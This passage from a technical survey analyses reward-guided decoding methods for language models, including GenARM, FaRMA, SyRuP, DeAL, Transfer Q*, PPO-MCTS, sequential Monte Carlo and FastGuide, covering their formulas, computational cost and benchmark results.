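### A reward made of log-probabilities

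Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a language model as the guide and define the reward of a response as its log-probability under that model:

r(text) = Σ_t log π_r(x_t | prefix_t)

where π_r is the guide, which they call an autoregressive reward model. Training uses pairs of complete responses and the usual pairwise loss:

−log σ(β_r · [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where β_r is a constant that sets the scale. Nobody labels individual tokens. During decoding, the guide's probability for each token, raised to the power of the guidance weight λ, multiplies the base model's probability:

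q(v | prefix) ∝ p(v | prefix) · π_r(v | prefix)^λ

Generating each token takes one pass through the base model and one through the guide. Suppose the base model gives "saint", "legend" and "idiot" probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the guide gives them 60%, 38% and 2%. With λ = 1, the combined probabilities are about 81%, 19% and 0.4%.

Unlike DExperts, GenARM doesn't divide by another model's probabilities, so some of its effect has nothing to do with preferences. If the guide were an exact copy of the base model, the formula would square every probability before rescaling, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. This would lower the probability of "idiot" from 9% to 1.6% even though the guide had learned nothing about politeness. In the main GenARM experiment, the guide started as a copy of the base model, so some of this sharpening probably remained after training. An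 untrained guide would have been a useful control.

### What this form can express

Xu and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a constant for each prompt, since such a constant affects neither preferences nor guidance. They prove that every reward has exactly one equivalent that is the log-probability of some distribution. To find it, exponentiate the reward and divide by the sum over all possible responses:

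π_r(text) = exp(r(text)) / Σ exp(r(other text))

The logarithm of this is the original reward minus a constant. They conclude that the guide can steer a base model towards any distribution that an ordinary reward model could.

This is true of distributions over whole texts, but GenARM rescales its probabilities at every token, which generally produces a different distribution. In the earlier example, the text that begins with token A has a reward of 0.6, the two that begin with B have rewards of 1 and 0, and the guidance weight is 4. With the weight built into the guide, the exponentiated rewards are 11.0, 54.6 and 1, so the guide gives B a probability of 55.6/66.6, or 83%. The base model gives A and B equal probability, so the guided probability of B is also 83%, whereas the exact rule gives 72%.

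The difference arises because the guide adds up the exponentiated rewards of everything that could follow B, while the exact rule averages them using the base model's probabilities. If ten equally good endings could follow B and only one could follow A, the guide would make B ten times as likely for no gain in reward. The harm is small in the two-token example, where GenARM's rule scores 0.73 on the whole-text objective and the exact rule scores 0.74.

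The theorem also assumes that the guide can represent any distribution. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) point out in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* that real one-pass guides can't. RAD and ARGS run each candidate token through every layer of the guide. A one-pass guide runs only the prefix through its layers, summarises it as a vector of d numbers, and compares that vector with a fixed vector for each token. Its scores are therefore a mixture of the same d basic patterns, whatever the prefix. A rule that allows some pairings of first name and surname and blocks others can require as many patterns as there are names.

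This limit may not matter for simpler attributes. Troshin and colleagues found that RAD's scores for toxicity and sentiment contained fewer patterns than a one-pass guide can represent. When they trained a one-pass guide to copy those scores, it matched RAD's balance of toxicity and fluency and did slightly better on sentiment. A one-pass guide trained directly on the original labels did slightly worse than RAD.

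### How one comparison is divided among the tokens

Pairwise training constrains only the totals for complete texts, so by itself it could put the whole reward on the last token. GenARM's token rewards are log-probabilities, so the exponentiated rewards of all possible next tokens must also add up to one at every step. Given the total for every possible text, only one way of dividing the totals among tokens satisfies this. The probability of a prefix has to equal the combined probability of all the texts that begin with it, and a token's reward is the logarithm of the prefix's probability with the token added divided by its probability without it. In the example, A gets −1.80 and B gets −0.18. After B, the token that leads to a reward of 1 gets −0.02 and the other gets −4.02. B's reward reflects what might follow, although the guide never searches through the continuations. A language model's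 probabilities are automatically consistent in this way, so GenARM doesn't need the penalty that NADO uses to keep its prefix scores consistent.

The constraint also prevents the guide from learning rewards that have no effect on decoding. An unconstrained guide could fit its training data by adding 5 to the reward of every token that might follow a promising beginning. That would raise the preferred response's total reward, but the 5 would cancel during decoding because every candidate token gets the same increase. GenARM's guide can raise one token's reward only by lowering the rewards of alternatives.

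Real training data covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Suppose people prefer advice to "respect their view" over advice to "ignore their view". The guide can fit this label by making "ignore" less likely. It can fit the label equally well by leaving the probability of "ignore" unchanged and making "their" less likely after it, but that comes too late to prevent the bad advice. Only patterns across many pairs, such as "ignore" appearing in rejected responses with different words after it, can favor the first solution.

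Xu and colleagues illustrate the learned split with two responses to a question about dealing with people who disagree. The guide gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel". This is weak evidence, because the rewards are plain log-probabilities and any language model might assign "cruel" a low probability in a piece of advice.

*LLMdoctor* argues that a guide trained on total rewards may reward neutral words such as "and" just to make the token rewards add up to the total. It instead gives one language model two instructions, one to be helpful and one to be unhelpful, and measures how much each token's log-probability differs between them. Tokens with a small difference get no reward. The others get a positive reward if they come from a preferred response and a negative one if they come from a rejected response. A smaller guide then learns from these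 token rewards. GPT-4o preferred LLMdoctor's responses to GenARM's in 58.5% of comparisons and GenARM's in 34.3%. However, this method also relies on a questionable assumption, since it gives a helpful phrase a negative reward if the phrase appears in a rejected response.

A related weakness is that log-probabilities depend heavily on wording. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained ordinary reward models and ones that use the log-ratio between a trained language model and its starting point on the same comparisons. The log-ratio models were usually less accurate when the test responses had been paraphrased or translated, though they did as well or better on mathematics and code. In a log-ratio model, raising the reward of one response doesn't necessarily raise the reward of a differently worded response with the same meaning,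 and can lower it.

Razin and colleagues also show that ranking finished texts well doesn't guarantee good guidance. They trained a log-ratio model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but never wrote a correct cycle. Guiding the starting model by adding this log-ratio with a weight of 1 would reproduce the trained model, so it would fail too. This doesn't necessarily mean the reward was split badly among tokens, because if the starting model almost never writes a correct cycle, even exact guidance with a moderate reward is very unlikely to produce one.

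### GenARM against ARGS, rollouts and DPO

Xu and colleagues repeated the main ARGS experiment with the same base model, a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, and 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. They added two methods that generate further text before choosing what to keep. Transfer-Q continues the text after each of 10 candidate tokens and scores the results with an ordinary reward model. CARDS builds the response from short segments selected with the same reward model. GPT-4 judged the responses.

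| Comparison | First method wins | Tie | Second method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM and ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% |
| GenARM and Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% |
| GenARM and CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% |
| GenARM and DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% |
| ARGS and DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% |

GenARM clearly beat ARGS and was level with DPO, since a lead of 3 percentage points on 300 prompts is well within sampling error. *LLMdoctor* found almost the same result for GenARM and DPO with GPT-4o as the judge. The win over Transfer-Q is weaker evidence about rollouts in general, because Transfer-Q continued each candidate for only 20 tokens to save time, so its reward model was still scoring unfinished responses.

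### A small guide for a larger model

GenARM's guide doesn't need the base model during training, so the same guide can steer a larger model. Xu and colleagues trained a guide with 7 billion parameters and used it to steer the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Tulu 2, a family of open models. They measured how often each guided model beat the unguided 7B model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. GenARM did better than ARGS and best-of-16 at all three sizes. It beat DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it closed more than 70% of the gap between the base model and a version fine-tuned with DPO.

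ARGS was at a disadvantage here. It produced gibberish at its original guidance weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4, but its longer responses still tended to break down.

The results were less favourable to GenARM when responses were compared with GPT-4's. At 70B, GenARM closed about half of the gap in the raw win rate and just over 60% of the gap in the length-corrected win rate. Best-of-16 beat GenARM on the corrected measure, and even beat the 70B model fine-tuned with DPO. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's much shorter responses, but the correction is meant to stop judges from rewarding length, so this doesn't seem a good reason to discount the result. In direct comparisons, however, GenARM beat best-of-16 at every size on both measures.

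*LLMdoctor* argues that this kind of guidance makes a large model imitate its small guide, which limits how well the large model can perform. In GenARM's formula, that happens only as the guidance weight λ becomes very large. At λ = 1, the two models' probabilities count equally. Later work has kept the design, and *UniARM* (2026) extends it to several preferences at once.

### A guide that looks for the best ending

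Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, introduced FaRMA, a one-pass guide whose scores don't have to be log-probabilities. Instead of normalisation, FaRMA uses a rule that ties each prefix score to the scores one token later:

V(prefix) = max_v V(prefix + v)

Applying the rule repeatedly makes the score of a prefix equal to the reward of the best text that could follow it. Training alternates between the usual pairwise loss on complete responses and the squared difference between the two sides of the rule, computed on prefixes of preferred responses. An ordinary reward model would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary to find the maximum score, but FaRMA computes all the scores in one pass.

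Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, FaRMA scores no prefix higher than one that can lead to the best response. They show that controlled decoding lacks this property, using an example in which one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability and another always leads to 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding ranks the second prefix higher, whereas FaRMA scores the two at 6 and 4.

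Whether FaRMA's choice is better depends on how reliably later guidance leads to the good ending. At a guidance weight of 1, the soft value of the risky prefix is 5.3, so the exact rule also favours it. At a weight of 0.1, its soft value is 1.7, and the exact rule favours the safe prefix. FaRMA's scores correspond to the limit of very strong guidance, where the base model's probabilities no longer matter. Taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary also tends to select tokens that the guide overrates, especially since most tokens never follow that prefix in the training data.

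They tested FaRMA on Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 1B and on HH-RLHF dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, and a separate reward model scored the responses.

| Method | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| CARDS | 1.73 | 1.92 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| FaRMA, half-size guide | not tested | 1.41 |
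| DPO | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 1.92 |

FaRMA called its reward model about 53 times per summary, compared with about 597 times for ARGS. On summaries, FaRMA scored as well as fine-tuning and clearly better than ARGS. The dialogue results are averages over only 50 responses, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.22, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Rashid and colleagues don't report a version trained without the maximum rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed. High rewards also didn't guarantee accuracy. In one sample, a woman complained that she always had to suggest plans with her boyfriend, but FaRMA's summary added that he was "more likely to reach out and suggest plans".

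### Following system prompts

Developers often control a chatbot through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its role, format or limits. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) attaches a small network to a frozen base model to help it follow these instructions more closely. The network takes the base model's internal states for the conversation so far and uses attention to find the relevant parts of the system prompt. From these it computes a vector and compares it with each token's output vector, which gives a reward for every possible next token in one pass. The network learns from pairs of responses to the same request, in which the rejected response follows a different system prompt.

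SyRuP adds a second signal that requires no training. The base model also processes the conversation with a neutral system prompt, and the difference between the two sets of logits shows which tokens the real system prompt favours. This resembles DExperts' logit difference, with one model under two prompts in place of two models. The score of each candidate is

s(v) = z_v + λ_r · r(v) + λ_c · (z_v − z_v^neutral)

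where z_v is the base model's logit. SyRuP picks the highest-scoring of the 10 most likely tokens, with λ_r = 0.05 and λ_c = 2.

The first test used Multifaceted-Bench, a set of 921 requests with detailed system prompts. GPT-4o mini scored the responses from 1 to 5. The second test used IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response follows instructions such as avoiding commas.

| Base model | Test | Base model alone | GenARM | SyRuP |
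|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Multifaceted-Bench | 3.25 | 3.74 | 3.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Multifaceted-Bench | 3.81 | 4.08 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Multifaceted-Bench | 3.91 | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 31.5% | 41.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval | 62.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 65.3% | 71.4% | 71.2% |

SyRuP's lead over GenARM on Multifaceted-Bench is statistically significant for all three models, but the differences between the two methods on IFEval are not. The largest gain came when a user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt over several turns. In that setting, Qwen2.5-1.5B followed the system prompt 6.5% of the time by itself, 9.6% with GenARM and 25.0% with SyRuP.

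Most of the improvement comes from the contrast between prompts. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Multifaceted-Bench, the trained reward alone scored 3.43, the contrast alone 3.68 and the combination 3.95. The reward alone did worse than GenARM, possibly because SyRuP's token rewards are not normalised. Part of the learned reward can then be an equal increase for all candidates, which does not affect the choice between them.

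The GenARM baseline also differs from the original method. Kim and colleagues define its reward as the log-ratio between a fine-tuned copy of the base model and the base model. If decoding adds this ratio to the base model's log-probabilities with their weight of 1, the base model cancels out and the baseline is the fine-tuned copy. In that case, the table compares SyRuP with fine-tuning rather than with another form of guidance.

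## What guidance costs, and what more or less computation buys

A one-pass guide runs once for each new token, while ARGS runs its reward model once for every candidate. How much this difference matters depends on the relative sizes of the guide and the base model.

### Counting the arithmetic

To process one token, a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, leaving out the parameters that store token embeddings. Deng and Raffel use this approximation to compare methods. The cost of a guided token relative to an unguided one is

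relative cost = 1 + n · N_guide / N_base

where n is the number of guide passes per token and N is a model's parameter count. By this count, GPT-2 Small has 85 million parameters, GPT-2 Medium 302 million and GPT-2 Large 708 million. RAD scores 20 candidates with GPT-2 Small, so on GPT-2 Large its relative cost is 1 + 20 × 85/708, or 3.4. The formula also reproduces Deng and Raffel's other figures:

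| Method | Guide | Passes per token | Cost on GPT-2 Large | Cost on LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | GPT-2 Small | 20 | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| GeDi | GPT-2 Medium | 2 | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | GPT-2 Large | 2 | 3.0 | 1.02 |

The guides differ in size, which hides how much computation it takes to score candidates separately. If DExperts used GPT-2 Small, as RAD does, guiding GPT-2 Large would take only 1.24 times the computation of running GPT-2 Large alone, and RAD would add ten times as much computation as DExperts. With a large enough base model, the difference hardly matters.

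The formula also explains why guides like RAD's score only a few candidates. If GPT-2 Small scored all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary, generating each token with GPT-2 Large would take about 6,000 times as much computation. Krause and colleagues point out that a bidirectional classifier such as BERT would need even more computation, because each new token changes the classifier's internal states for all the earlier ones.

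In the main ARGS experiment, the guide was as large as the base model and scored ten candidates per token, so guided generation took 11 times the computation of the base model alone. A one-pass guide of the same size would take twice the computation. Steering only the uncertain tokens lowers n, the average number of guide passes per token. If ARGS intervened at 20% of tokens, for example, n would fall from 10 to 2.

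Best-of-K takes K · (1 + N_guide / N_base) times as much compute as generating one text with the base model alone, because the base model writes K texts and the reward model processes each one once. When the two models are the same size, ARGS with ten candidates takes about as much compute as best-of-5 or best-of-6.

Deng and Raffel's estimate leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the text. This part adds a fraction of about c/(12d) to the computation for a pass, where c is the number of tokens in the context and d is the width of the model. Their texts stayed below 50 tokens, so it added less than 1%. At 10,000 tokens, a guide as narrow as GPT-2 Small would need about twice as much computation per token as the estimate gives, while LLaMA 65B would need only 10% more. RAD's overhead would then rise from 3% to about 5%.

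The guide also has to be trained, but only once. Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, fine-tuned their small pair of toxicity models in about three hours on one GPU and their large pair in about 16 hours. The sentiment pairs, which had much less training data, took one to seven minutes.

### Measured times

Krause and colleagues timed texts of 256 tokens. GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token by itself, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens, and GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds per continuation. Khanov and colleagues reported only that ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding when it scored ten candidates. They didn't give the size of the reward model for that test, so the table includes estimates for both sizes they used with this family of models.

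| Base model | Guidance | Relative cost by the formula | Measured relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GeDi | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | GeDi | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts, small pair | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts, medium pair | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts, large anti-expert only | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | DExperts, large pair | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| OPT-2.7b | ARGS | 1.3 or 2.2 | 1.9 |

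Most of the measured times are longer than the amount of arithmetic would lead one to expect, and the gap is widest for the small DExperts pair. One likely reason is that a network's layers run one after another, and each takes some time to start however little arithmetic it contains. The large pair has more than six times as many parameters as the small pair but only three times as many layers, and it added 2.6 times as much running time. Shrinking a guide therefore reduces running time by less than it reduces arithmetic, especially if the smaller model still has many layers.

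The gap between estimated computation and measured time is larger for PPLM. Deng and Raffel estimate that it needs 4 times as much computation as unguided generation, assuming one gradient step per token. The timed versions used ten steps, which would raise the estimate to about 31 times. PPLM took 52 times as long as unguided generation in Krause and colleagues' test and 270 times as long in Liu and colleagues' test.

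### Memory, batching and waiting

To generate one token, a graphics processor has to load all of the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Once the weights are loaded, scoring ten candidates together may take only slightly longer than scoring one. Khanov and colleagues suggest scoring candidates in parallel to speed up ARGS. This helps most when the processor is serving a single user, because a busy server already processes many users' tokens together and has less spare capacity for the extra candidates.

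Some models can also run at the same time on separate processors. The base model, expert and anti-expert in DExperts can do this because they all process the same prefix, but in RAD and ARGS, the guide can't start scoring until the base model has produced its list of candidates.

Caching saves computation but uses memory. For each token, a transformer stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, and reuses them when it processes later tokens. A reward model the size of LLaMA-7B stores about half a megabyte per token in a 16-bit format. A 1,000-token text therefore needs about 0.5 gigabytes, and copying the cache for each of ten candidates takes about 5 gigabytes. Deng and Raffel acknowledge that tracking and copying these caches slows RAD's generation. In principle, the candidates could share one cache for the prefix, since they differ only in the last token.

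The same sharing could reduce the computation ARGS needs at the start of a response. Khanov and colleagues' formula for that computation counts the whole prompt once for each of the k candidates, but a reward model that reads from left to right needs to process the prompt only once.

### Guides with different tokens

Unlike the guides in GeDi and DExperts, a guide that scores candidates one at a time doesn't have to share the base model's tokens, because it can convert each candidate's text into its own tokens. But this conversion can invalidate the guide's cache. If the base model writes "patient" and then adds "ly", the guide may represent the result as a single token, "patiently", and have to discard its stored state for "patient" and process the new token.

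The guide may also give distorted scores if the text ends partway through one of its usual tokens. Deng and Raffel therefore recommend using a smaller model from the base model's family as the guide. Other workarounds include matching tokens by spelling, as ThinkLogit does, and converting both models' predictions into probabilities for the next byte. The problem is less serious for methods that score longer passages, because it affects at most the last few characters.

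### Checking several tokens at once

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up ordinary generation, can also work with guidance. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model computes its probabilities for all of them in one pass. If the draft model gave a token probability d and the target probability is q, the algorithm accepts the token with probability min(1, q/d). At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from a distribution proportional to max(0, q − d) and discards the rest of the draft. The resulting text has exactly the same distribution as text written one token at a time.

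With guidance, q is the guided probability. A one-pass guide or an expert pair can supply the scores needed at every drafted position in one pass per model. A guide like RAD's has to score every candidate at each position, so a four-token draft with 20 candidates per position requires 80 scores.

The saving depends on how often the algorithm accepts the drafted tokens. With four-token drafts and an 80% chance of accepting each token, a round produces 3.4 tokens on average, including the token that replaces a rejected one or follows a fully accepted draft. At 60%, it produces 2.3. Strong guidance moves the target away from what an unguided draft model would write, which lowers the acceptance rate. Using the expert from an expert pair as the draft model might help.

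### Finishing the text from each candidate

More computation can also replace a trained prefix score. A rollout continues the text after each candidate token and scores the result, so an ordinary reward model or a simple program can serve as the guide. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, extend each candidate by up to 32 tokens, always taking the most likely next token. They choose the candidate with the highest value of

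log p(text so far) + λ · h(text with its continuation)

where h is the score for the attribute. Some rules don't need a rollout. If a text must never contain a certain pattern, for example, a program can reject a prefix as soon as the pattern appears.

In one test, the models had to write a sentence containing three to five given words, with ten candidates per token. In another, they had to summarise a news article in at most ten words, with five candidates per token. The prompts stated these requirements whether or not DeAL was used.

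| Base model | Requirement | Success with the prompt alone | Success with DeAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-instruct | All the words | 62% | 80% |
| MPT-7B-instruct | All the words | 71% | 85% |
| Dolly-v2-3B | All the words | 30% | 51% |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | Length | 16% | 73% |
| MPT-7B-instruct | Length | 3% | 53% |

The length results show why rollouts help. A ten-word summary usually fits within 32 tokens, so the program could check a complete text for every candidate. But the candidates still have to include a good opening. When Falcon used DeAL without the limit in the prompt, its success rate was only 44%, and only 48% of its summaries were faithful to the article, compared with 79% for the prompt alone and 72% for DeAL with the limit in the prompt.

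With ten continuations of 32 tokens, DeAL requires up to 320 extra passes through the base model for every token it writes. Huang and colleagues say that DeAL makes decoding slower but don't report running times. Best-of-K sampling is simpler and might have done as well with less computation. If every set of words were equally difficult, Falcon could write four sentences and have a 98% chance that at least one contained all the words. Some sets are harder than others, so the real chance would be lower, but the experiment still needed a best-of-K comparison.

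DeAL used small reward models with 125 million parameters to guide MPT-7B-instruct toward harmless responses. When the model was given harmful requests, human annotators judged 43% of its responses harmless without guidance, 63% with a safety prompt and 100% with DeAL. Reranking complete responses from beam search achieved only 40%. When the researchers added "Assistant: To do that," to the end of each request, 20% of responses were harmless with the safety prompt and 73% with DeAL. All these percentages are rounded multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each test had only 30 prompts.

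A rollout that follows only the most likely continuation can also miss a risk. The sentence that can end in "saint", "legend" or "idiot" is most likely to end in "saint", so this rollout would give the prefix the full reward for politeness despite the 9% chance of an insult.

If the base model finishes the text, the average reward doesn't reflect the help that guidance will give later. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a model already fine-tuned for the reward to finish the text after each of ten candidates. This fine-tuned model also supplies the candidates and their starting probabilities.

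The earlier choice between tokens A and B shows the effect. Texts that begin with A always earn 0.6, while those that begin with B earn 1 or 0 with equal probability under the base model. At a guidance weight of 4, a perfectly fine-tuned model would reach the good ending after B 98% of the time, so B's estimated reward rises from 0.5 to 0.98. This corrects the average-reward rule's preference for A but makes B too likely. The fine-tuned model already chooses B with the exact probability, 72%, and adding guidance raises this to 92%.

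GPT-4 compared the responses to 300 prompts in each of three setups. Transfer Q* won or tied 70% to 77% of the time against the fine-tuned model alone, 68% to 74% against ARGS on the same fine-tuned model, and 65% to 67% against controlled decoding. The last comparison is weak because Chakraborty and colleagues used an approximate version of controlled decoding without a trained guide. Counting ties as wins also inflates all the figures.

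Transfer Q* needs even more computation than DeAL because it continues each text to the end. For a response of 128 tokens, ten completions at every position add up to 81,280 tokens, or 635 for each token in the final response. Best-of-635, which generates 635 full responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, would generate the same number of tokens. The paper's main results don't include running times.

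### Tree search with a value model

Tree search uses more computation to explore promising continuations than others. It has to score many unfinished texts, which ordinary reward models may do badly. *TreeBoN* (2024) reports that, for responses longer than 128 tokens, a reward model's score for the first third of a response correlated only weakly with its score for the whole.

*Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses a guide that developers often already have. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second model to predict the final reward from an unfinished text, and developers usually discard this value model after training. The paper's method, PPO-MCTS, keeps the value model and uses it to guide the fine-tuned language model.

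Before writing each token, PPO-MCTS builds a tree of possible continuations in a series of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current prefix and moves down the tree by repeatedly choosing the token with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the token's estimated reward, p is its probability under the language model, N is the number of visits to the prefix, n is the number of visits to the token, and c is a constant. The second term favors likely tokens that the search has rarely visited. When the search reaches a new prefix, the value model scores it, and the algorithm updates the estimates along the path back to the start. After the last simulation, the algorithm is most likely to choose the tokens with the most visits.

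In one example, the model had to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. Its most likely next word was "bad", but after the search it was "person", which led to a positive sentence.

| Test | PPO model alone | Best-of-K | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 52.4% | 51.5% (K = 50) | 86.7% |
| Negative continuations of positive prompts | 65.3% | 65.6% (K = 50) | 91.1% |
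| Average maximum toxicity | 0.188 | 0.178 (K = 20) | 0.124 |

People also preferred the sentiment of the guided texts, by 49% to 27% for positive steering and 47% to 29% for negative steering, but found these texts less relevant to the prompt. On chatbot responses, the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75.

The comparison with best-of-K is misleading because it selected the winning text by the value model's score, not the reward model's. A model that succeeds about half the time should usually produce several good texts in 50 continuations. The success rate barely changed, so selecting among finished texts by the value model's score was almost random. PPO-MCTS, by contrast, used the actual reward whenever its search reached the end of a text.

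Two other tests on chatbot responses are more informative, but they don't show how much the tree contributes. Replacing the value model with the reward model lowered the average reward to 1.70, slightly below the model without search. Choosing each token from the value model's scores, without a tree, lowered it to 0.89. But this version ignored the language model's probabilities when choosing among the candidates, whereas ordinary guided decoding uses them.

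With 50 simulations per token and a value model as large as the language model, PPO-MCTS is up to 100 times slower than ordinary sampling. Reusing part of the search tree after each token saves some time, but the researchers don't report how much. Running more simulations generally improved control and diversity but made the text less fluent. Training with PPO for four times as long, instead of searching, gave less control over sentiment.

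### Several drafts that compete

Sequential Monte Carlo, the basis of Zhao and colleagues' method, uses several parallel drafts to correct a guide's mistakes. It copies or drops drafts according to their weights, which measure how much the guidance has under- or overrepresented each one. The weight of a finished draft is

w = p(text) · exp(λ · r(text)) / g(text)

where p is its probability under the base model, r is its reward and g is the probability that the guided model would write it. During generation, a prefix score takes the place of the final reward.

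The choice between A and B shows how the correction works. Suppose a faulty guide gives both tokens the same score, so each appears in half of the drafts, although the exact rule requires 72% for B. Suppose also that the guide steers the token after B correctly. The weight is then 11.0 for every draft that begins with A and 27.8 for every draft that begins with B. If the algorithm finally picks one draft in proportion to these weights, the probability of B depends on the number of drafts:

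| Drafts | Probability of B | Generation cost relative to one guided text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 61% | 2 |
| 4 | 67% | 4 |
| 8 | 69% | 8 |
| Unlimited | 72% | |

In this example, most of the improvement comes from the first few drafts because both tokens are common. If the guide gave B a probability of only 1%, usually none of the eight drafts would begin with B, and no choice of weights could recover B.

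Best-of-K also writes several texts, but it compares them only at the end. Sequential Monte Carlo can drop a poor draft early and use the computation to continue a copy of a better one. The main risk is that an inaccurate prefix score can make it drop a draft that would have ended well. Frequent copying can also leave several drafts with the same beginning, so implementations often copy only when the drafts' weights are very uneven.

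### Guidance for diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a fully masked response and fill in the tokens gradually, in any order. To guide one, a program fills the remaining gaps with a rough guess, scores the result with a reward model and computes how changes to the logits would affect the reward. It adds this gradient to the logits and then fills in the next token. Ordinary guidance repeats the whole procedure for every token.

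Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, found that guidance made generation 3.5 to 4.4 times slower, so guidance took more than 70% of the running time. Their method computes the gradient once and uses it for a group of up to eight tokens. It still fills in the tokens one at a time and updates the base model's logits after each one. To save time, it recomputes the model's internal states only near the latest token and the next position. If the most likely token at a position has a probability below 0.5, FastGuide leaves that position masked until a later round.

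Updating the logits matters because tokens chosen at the same time may not fit together. In one example, a guided model that filled in several tokens at once failed to expand "CPA" into "Certified Public Accountant". Thaker and colleagues counted pairs of tokens in which choosing one made the other much less likely. Guidance raised the average number of these conflicts per prompt from 1.04 to 2.47.

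The main tests used responses of 128 tokens and a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each method generated four responses per prompt, and the reward reported is for the best of the four. A separate language model rated quality from 1 to 5. The results below are for Dream-7B on RM-Bench, a set of prompts that includes mathematics, coding and safety.

| Method | Seconds per response | Reward | Quality rating |
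|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 6.3 | 4.41 | 4.06 |
| New gradient for every token | 22.9 | 5.42 | 4.15 |
| Shared gradient, several tokens at once | 5.8 | 2.32 | 3.61 |
| FastGuide | 6.2 | 4.70 | 4.04 |

Across three sets of prompts and two base models, FastGuide was 2.8 to 4.4 times faster than computing a new gradient for every token, but it kept only 16% to 82% of the slower method's gain in reward. It still earned a higher reward than unguided generation and took at most a third longer. But the separate judge's ratings of FastGuide and unguided generation differed by at most 0.05 points, and even the slower method improved the quality rating by only 0.03 to 0.09 points. In the time the slower method took to write four responses, unguided generation could have written 14 to 17, and the main comparison doesn't test whether the best of those would have been better.

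## Strength of guidance and combinations of attributes

The guidance weight determines how far a guide can override the base model. If the guide's signal is d higher for one token than for another, a weight of w raises the first token's logit by w · d relative to the second's.

### One prefix at three weights

If the sentence ends in "saint", "legend" or "idiot", a guide might estimate its chance of being polite at 0.90, 0.95 or 0.10, respectively. The method raises each estimate to the power w, multiplies it by the word's base probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

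| Weight | saint | legend | idiot | Chance of a polite sentence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 84% | 0 |
| 1 | 71.3% | 27.7% | 1.1% | 91% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 67.5% | 32.5% | under 0.001% | 92% | 0.10 |
| 30 | 34.9% | 65.1% | 0% | 93% | 0.41 |

A weight of 1 removes most of the insults. Raising the weight from 5 to 30 quadruples the KL divergence and makes the sentence only slightly more likely to be polite. That gain depends entirely on the small difference between 0.90 and 0.95, which could easily be an error in the guide. As the weight grows further, all the probability moves to the token with the highest guide score.

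A negative weight reverses the guidance. Liu and colleagues used the same pair of DExperts models for both sentiments, with a weight of 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text.

Weights from different methods are not comparable because their guides score on different scales. A gap of 5 logits corresponds to a score difference of 0.1 at RAD's weight of 50, but 3.3 at ARGS's weight of 1.5.

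### When the weight has a probabilistic meaning

For an attribute that a text either has or lacks, Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1. Yang and Klein call any other value "unprincipled" for modelling text that has the attribute.

A numerical reward has no natural weight. In the target p(text) · exp(λ · r(text)), the weight λ sets how much KL divergence one point of reward offsets, and every positive value defines a valid target. But the soft value depends on λ, so a guide trained to predict it at one weight is only approximately right at another.

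A power of a probability can also define a valid target for whole texts. If w is a whole number, multiplying p(text) by P(a | text)^w gives the distribution of texts that w independent readers would all judge polite. The difficulty arises at the token level, because the exact rule averages P(a | text)^w over the possible completions, whereas the usual shortcut averages P(a | text) first and then raises that average to the power w.

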